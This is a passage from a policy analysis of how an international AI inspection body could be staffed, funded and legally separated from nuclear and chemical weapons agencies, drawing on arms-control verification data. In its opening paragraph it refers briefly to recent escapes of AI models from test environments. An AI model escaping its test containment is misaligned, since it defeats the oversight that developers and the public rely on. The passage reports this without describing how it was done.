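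Belfield replies that training a frontier model still requires enormous, visible data centres. This is a good answer for a limit on training, but does not help once someone has copied a finished model. He also expects independent tests of AI models to produce the evidence of danger that governments now lack. The *Foreign Affairs* analysis, however, argues that the recent escapes of AI models from test environments are too remote from most people's lives to sustain political pressure for years.

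Enforcement is a further weakness. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the IAEA and OPCW can investigate a breach but depend on governments to punish it. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria from tougher measures in the Security Council. An AI agency could do little more than the OPCW did if the United States or China broke the rules, but it could still give other governments reliable information about the breach.

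Nuclear experience can still be useful despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works and concludes that governments can still learn what to avoid from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an earlier comparison with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering that found none of them a perfect model.

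Belfield contrasts his plan with a proposed organisation that would certify whole countries, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators. The proposed body would take far fewer inspectors from older agencies, because a few teams could review national AI authorities without watching each data centre. But the United States and China would each have to rely on the other's officials to police that country's companies, so this design would suit safety standards better than a pause between rivals.

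### Who inspects under existing treaties

Past agreements suggest how governments might divide the work of verification. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) classifies 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more members, the parties inspected each other in 53 per cent of mechanisms, while bodies created by the treaty handled 26 per cent and outside bodies 21 per cent.

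Institutional bodies ran 21 per cent of the 99 mechanisms but conducted 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, or 69 per cent. If each challenge verification counts as one mechanism, 43 per cent of the institutional mechanisms were challenge verifications, compared with 5 per cent of those run by the parties. Institutional inspectors could also access wider areas, while countries inspecting each other tended to examine particular items more closely.

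Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters when one state accuses another. This is plausible, but they have only nine cases, and institutions appear mostly in treaties with many members. Those treaties may need challenge procedures for other reasons. A treaty's challenge procedure may also go unused, as the CWC's challenge inspections have.

The researchers recommend starting with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate for later. Nuclear agencies would lose fewer staff if the two arrangements then shared the work permanently, with American and Chinese officials making the routine visits and a small international team handling challenge inspections. If each country received 20 challenge inspections a year, the maximum in the MIRI draft, and each inspection took ten people five days, the total would be 2,000 days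 of work. Twenty inspectors could do that by each spending 100 days a year on site, whereas a continuous presence at 100 data centres would take more than a thousand inspectors.

### Choices that could protect older institutions

A levy on data-centre spending or a fee on each chip would let industry fund the AI body without drawing on the dues that support the IAEA and OPCW. There are international precedents for industry funding. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into funds that compensate victims of tanker spills. Makers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests pay the WHO about $28 million a year, half the running cost of the laboratory network that tracks flu viruses.

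The main objection is that companies could gain influence over their inspectors. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the WHO during the 2009 flu pandemic as a warning. A fixed formula for what companies pay would reduce this risk, especially if governments collected the money and companies had no vote on the budget.

Joint training would enlarge the supply of inspectors. The AI body could pay the IAEA to train more people in seals, inventories and sampling than either body needed at once. The two could also share laboratories for testing tamper-resistant equipment. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that cooperating countries can build institutions that none could build alone, such as shared certification authorities. The British and American AI safety institutes agreed in 2024 to test a model together and explore staff exchanges. But Britain and the United States are allies,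 and rivals would worry more that a shared laboratory could leak secrets.

Separate legal triggers would stop a breach of the AI treaty from automatically ending other treaties. The AI treaty could allow suspension only for breaches of its own rules. Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements to cover different parts of their draft, as happened with the IAEA, the NPT and START. General treaty law already supports this separation, since a serious breach gives the other party grounds to suspend the treaty that was broken. The NPT allows withdrawal only over extraordinary events "related to the subject matter" of the treaty. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that an AI agency would need to specify what leads to closer scrutiny and how its responses would escalate.

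Inspections with a separate legal basis can continue when others stop, as happened in Iraq. While the wider UN inspections were suspended after 1998, the IAEA returned each January from 2000 to 2002 to check declared uranium under Iraq's ordinary safeguards agreement. These visits kept a small part of the inspection system running, though they could not reveal secret nuclear work.

However, states can link treaties politically even when the treaties are legally separate. New START had a similar withdrawal clause, and Russia still suspended the treaty over Ukraine. Separate triggers would also rule out bargains in which each treaty depends on the other, so they best suit treaties that can last without each other.

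Staggering meetings would help small delegations. Governments could keep AI meetings out of weeks reserved for the BWC or NPT, and postpone multilateral AI talks until they had finished the pandemic annex. The BWC is a precedent for negotiating on related weapons one at a time, since its members promised to continue negotiating on chemical weapons, although that treaty took another 20 years.

Supporters of a pause would probably refuse to wait that long. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General called for AI safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). A reasonable compromise would let the United States and China start at once and schedule the wider talks around existing meetings.

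Besides spreading out recruitment, staged adoption would let governments find faults while the system is small. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing tools such as remote video inspections under American export controls before using them in an international agreement. China might distrust methods that Washington developed to restrict Chinese access to chips, so joint trials would be better preparation for a treaty. But governments could stop after an easy first stage, and Scher and colleagues warn that delay lets chips spread and makes them harder to track.

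Cihon and colleagues mention expiry dates and adding modules over time as ways to keep an institution adaptable. An expiry date would let governments close a failing AI body without affecting the others, but it would require another negotiation and make a permanent career there less attractive.

### When the protections conflict

Sharing staff between the AI and nuclear agencies would make a dispute under one treaty more likely to affect the other. If the same people inspected both chips and uranium, a government that accused them of spying on AI companies could also bar them from nuclear plants. States can already reject individual IAEA inspectors, and Iran barred several experienced ones in 2023. The agencies could share training and equipment but keep separate inspection teams and databases. They could also require inspectors to wait a year or two before moving from one agency to the other.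 These limits would reduce the savings from sharing staff, but a scandal in one agency would do less harm to the other.

Generous industry funding for the AI body could relieve the older agencies' budgets but let the AI body outbid them for inspectors. Governments could limit this by using the same pay scale at all the agencies for jobs that require the same skills, and by having the AI body borrow nuclear inspectors for fixed periods with a guaranteed post to return to. Specialists in AI hardware would still need higher pay.
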